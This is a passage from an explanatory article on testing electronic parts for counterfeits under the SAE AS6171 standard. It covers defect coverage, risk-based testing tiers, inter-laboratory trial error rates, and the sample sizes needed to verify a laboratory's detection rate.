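The buyer then sets limits on total time and cost, and a program looks for the tests that give the highest coverage within them. For the most critical uses, the method maximizes coverage whatever the cost. Suppose the buyer in the example can afford one more test. A third test for sanding marks, with a confidence of 0.5, would raise coverage by 4.5 percentage points. A test for the wrong die with the same confidence would add 7.5 points, so it is the better purchase even though that defect is rarer.

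Multiplying the confidences in this way is valid only if the tests fail independently. Two tests for sanding marks don't fail independently, because a forger who leaves no marks defeats both. The larger problem is that the confidences are expert opinions. In *SAE AS6171*, Azarian (2022), who chaired the standard's committee at the time, listed "unbiased data on effectiveness of tests" among the things still needed.

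Coverage averages over defects, not over fakes, so it is also different from a detection rate. Suppose the confidence for every defect is 65%. A crude fake with three independent defects would escape 4% of the time, but a fake with one defect would escape 35% of the time. Richman, Azarian and colleagues (2025), in *Analysis of Standards-Based Counterfeit Microelectronics Detection Methods*, found few defects in two of the cloned part numbers they studied. A counterfeiter could have corrected all of those defects, so a high coverage figure gives little assurance of catching clones like these.

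### How AS6171 ties the tests to the risk

Azarian describes how a buyer uses the standard to score a part's risk. The score combines the likelihood that the supplier's part is counterfeit, the worst effect a failed part could have on the product, and the worst consequence if the product itself fails. The buyer adjusts the score for how hard the part is to find and for earlier reports of problems. The result determines which of the standard's five testing tiers the part needs.

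If nobody tells the laboratory the risk, it must use at least the Moderate tier. Azarian's example for complex chips at that tier has ten tests:

- five external inspections, namely a general one of the whole lot, a detailed one of a sample, and checks for remarking, resurfacing and wrong dimensions
- two X-ray fluorescence tests, one of the coating on the pins and one of other materials
- a flat X-ray image
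- decapsulation
- a basic electrical test at room temperature

The target confidence for each defect at this tier is 65%. The standard classes a defect as under-covered if the chosen tests fall short of that target, and as not covered if they can't detect it at all. AS6171 lists 69 defects in total.

The laboratory starts with the cheapest, easiest and most effective tests, so a crude fake may fail before anyone has paid for the slow ones. SAE International's *AS6171/1 Suspect/Counterfeit Test Evaluation Method* (2016) requires the laboratory to then give the customer the coverage figure and both lists of poorly covered defects. The lists are probably more useful than the figure. A customer worried about clones can check them to see whether the tests would have found a wrong die, since tests with an average coverage of 76% could still miss one. The coverage calculation leaves out tampered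 chips.

### Laboratories that tested the same parts

The 11-laboratory trial behind Cohen and Lee's error rates is the clearest public comparison. Each laboratory received one counterfeit part and one authentic part, and had to say which was which. One laboratory passed the counterfeit, two rejected the authentic part, and another could not reach a conclusion. So seven or eight of the 11 judged both parts correctly, depending on whether the laboratory that passed the counterfeit also rejected the authentic part.

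Cohen and Lee's rates of 18% and 28% fit these results only if the undecided laboratory counts as wrong on both parts. Without it, one of ten laboratories missed the fake and two of ten raised a false alarm. With so few laboratories, one miss in ten is compatible with a true miss rate of anywhere from almost zero to about 45%, and a different fake might have been much easier or harder to catch. The same uncertainty applies to the table of costs above.

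Foster reports that several later or similar trials produced error rates as high as 64%, and that rates typically exceeded 10%. If two laboratories each make independent mistakes on 10% of parts, they will disagree on 18% of them. Foster also found large differences between laboratories. Those with high staff turnover were less accurate, and results improved from year to year after the organizers gave each laboratory feedback. This suggests that much of the error comes from people interpreting the results, and that training can reduce it. The public summary does not give the number of laboratories or parts, so readers cannot tell how typical the 64% is.

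The University of Maryland ran a more elaborate blind study with SMT Corporation from 2019 to 2020. Richman (2022) describes 11 kinds of part, each in authentic and counterfeit versions, with some of the counterfeits being clones. Laboratories tested five of the 11 kinds under AS6171 and recorded which of the 69 defects they saw.

The laboratories reported substantially different defects. They may still have reached the same verdicts, since two inspectors can reject the same chip for different reasons. But the disagreement is a problem for defect coverage, which depends on how reliably a laboratory finds each defect. Richman nevertheless concluded that the standard's methods work on remarked, recycled and cloned parts if laboratories follow them, and that external visual inspection did particularly well on every part.

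The same study tried electrical signatures and automated image recognition. Both methods separated or recognized parts accurately, but each laboratory received different part numbers, so the results can't be compared.

In 2025, nine years after AS6171 was published, Richman and colleagues described their results as the first collection of quantitative data on counterfeit testing, including the performance of individual methods. Their paper covers tests by one laboratory, so it cannot show how much laboratories differ.

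No public source appears to give named laboratories' error rates on a large set of parts whose authenticity is already known, so a buyer usually has no independent figure for checking a laboratory's claim of reliable detection. Accreditation under AS6171 shows that a laboratory has suitable equipment, procedures and training, but Foster warns that actual effectiveness can differ considerably from the coverage figure, depending on who does the testing.

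A large buyer could measure the error rates itself by mixing known fakes and known genuine parts into its shipments without telling the laboratory which they are. Foster recommends that military programs organize such comparisons. By the sampling formula, a laboratory that catches 20 fakes out of 20 could still have a true miss rate as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 5%, it would have to catch 59 out of 59. Putting the same limit on false alarms would take about as many genuine parts.
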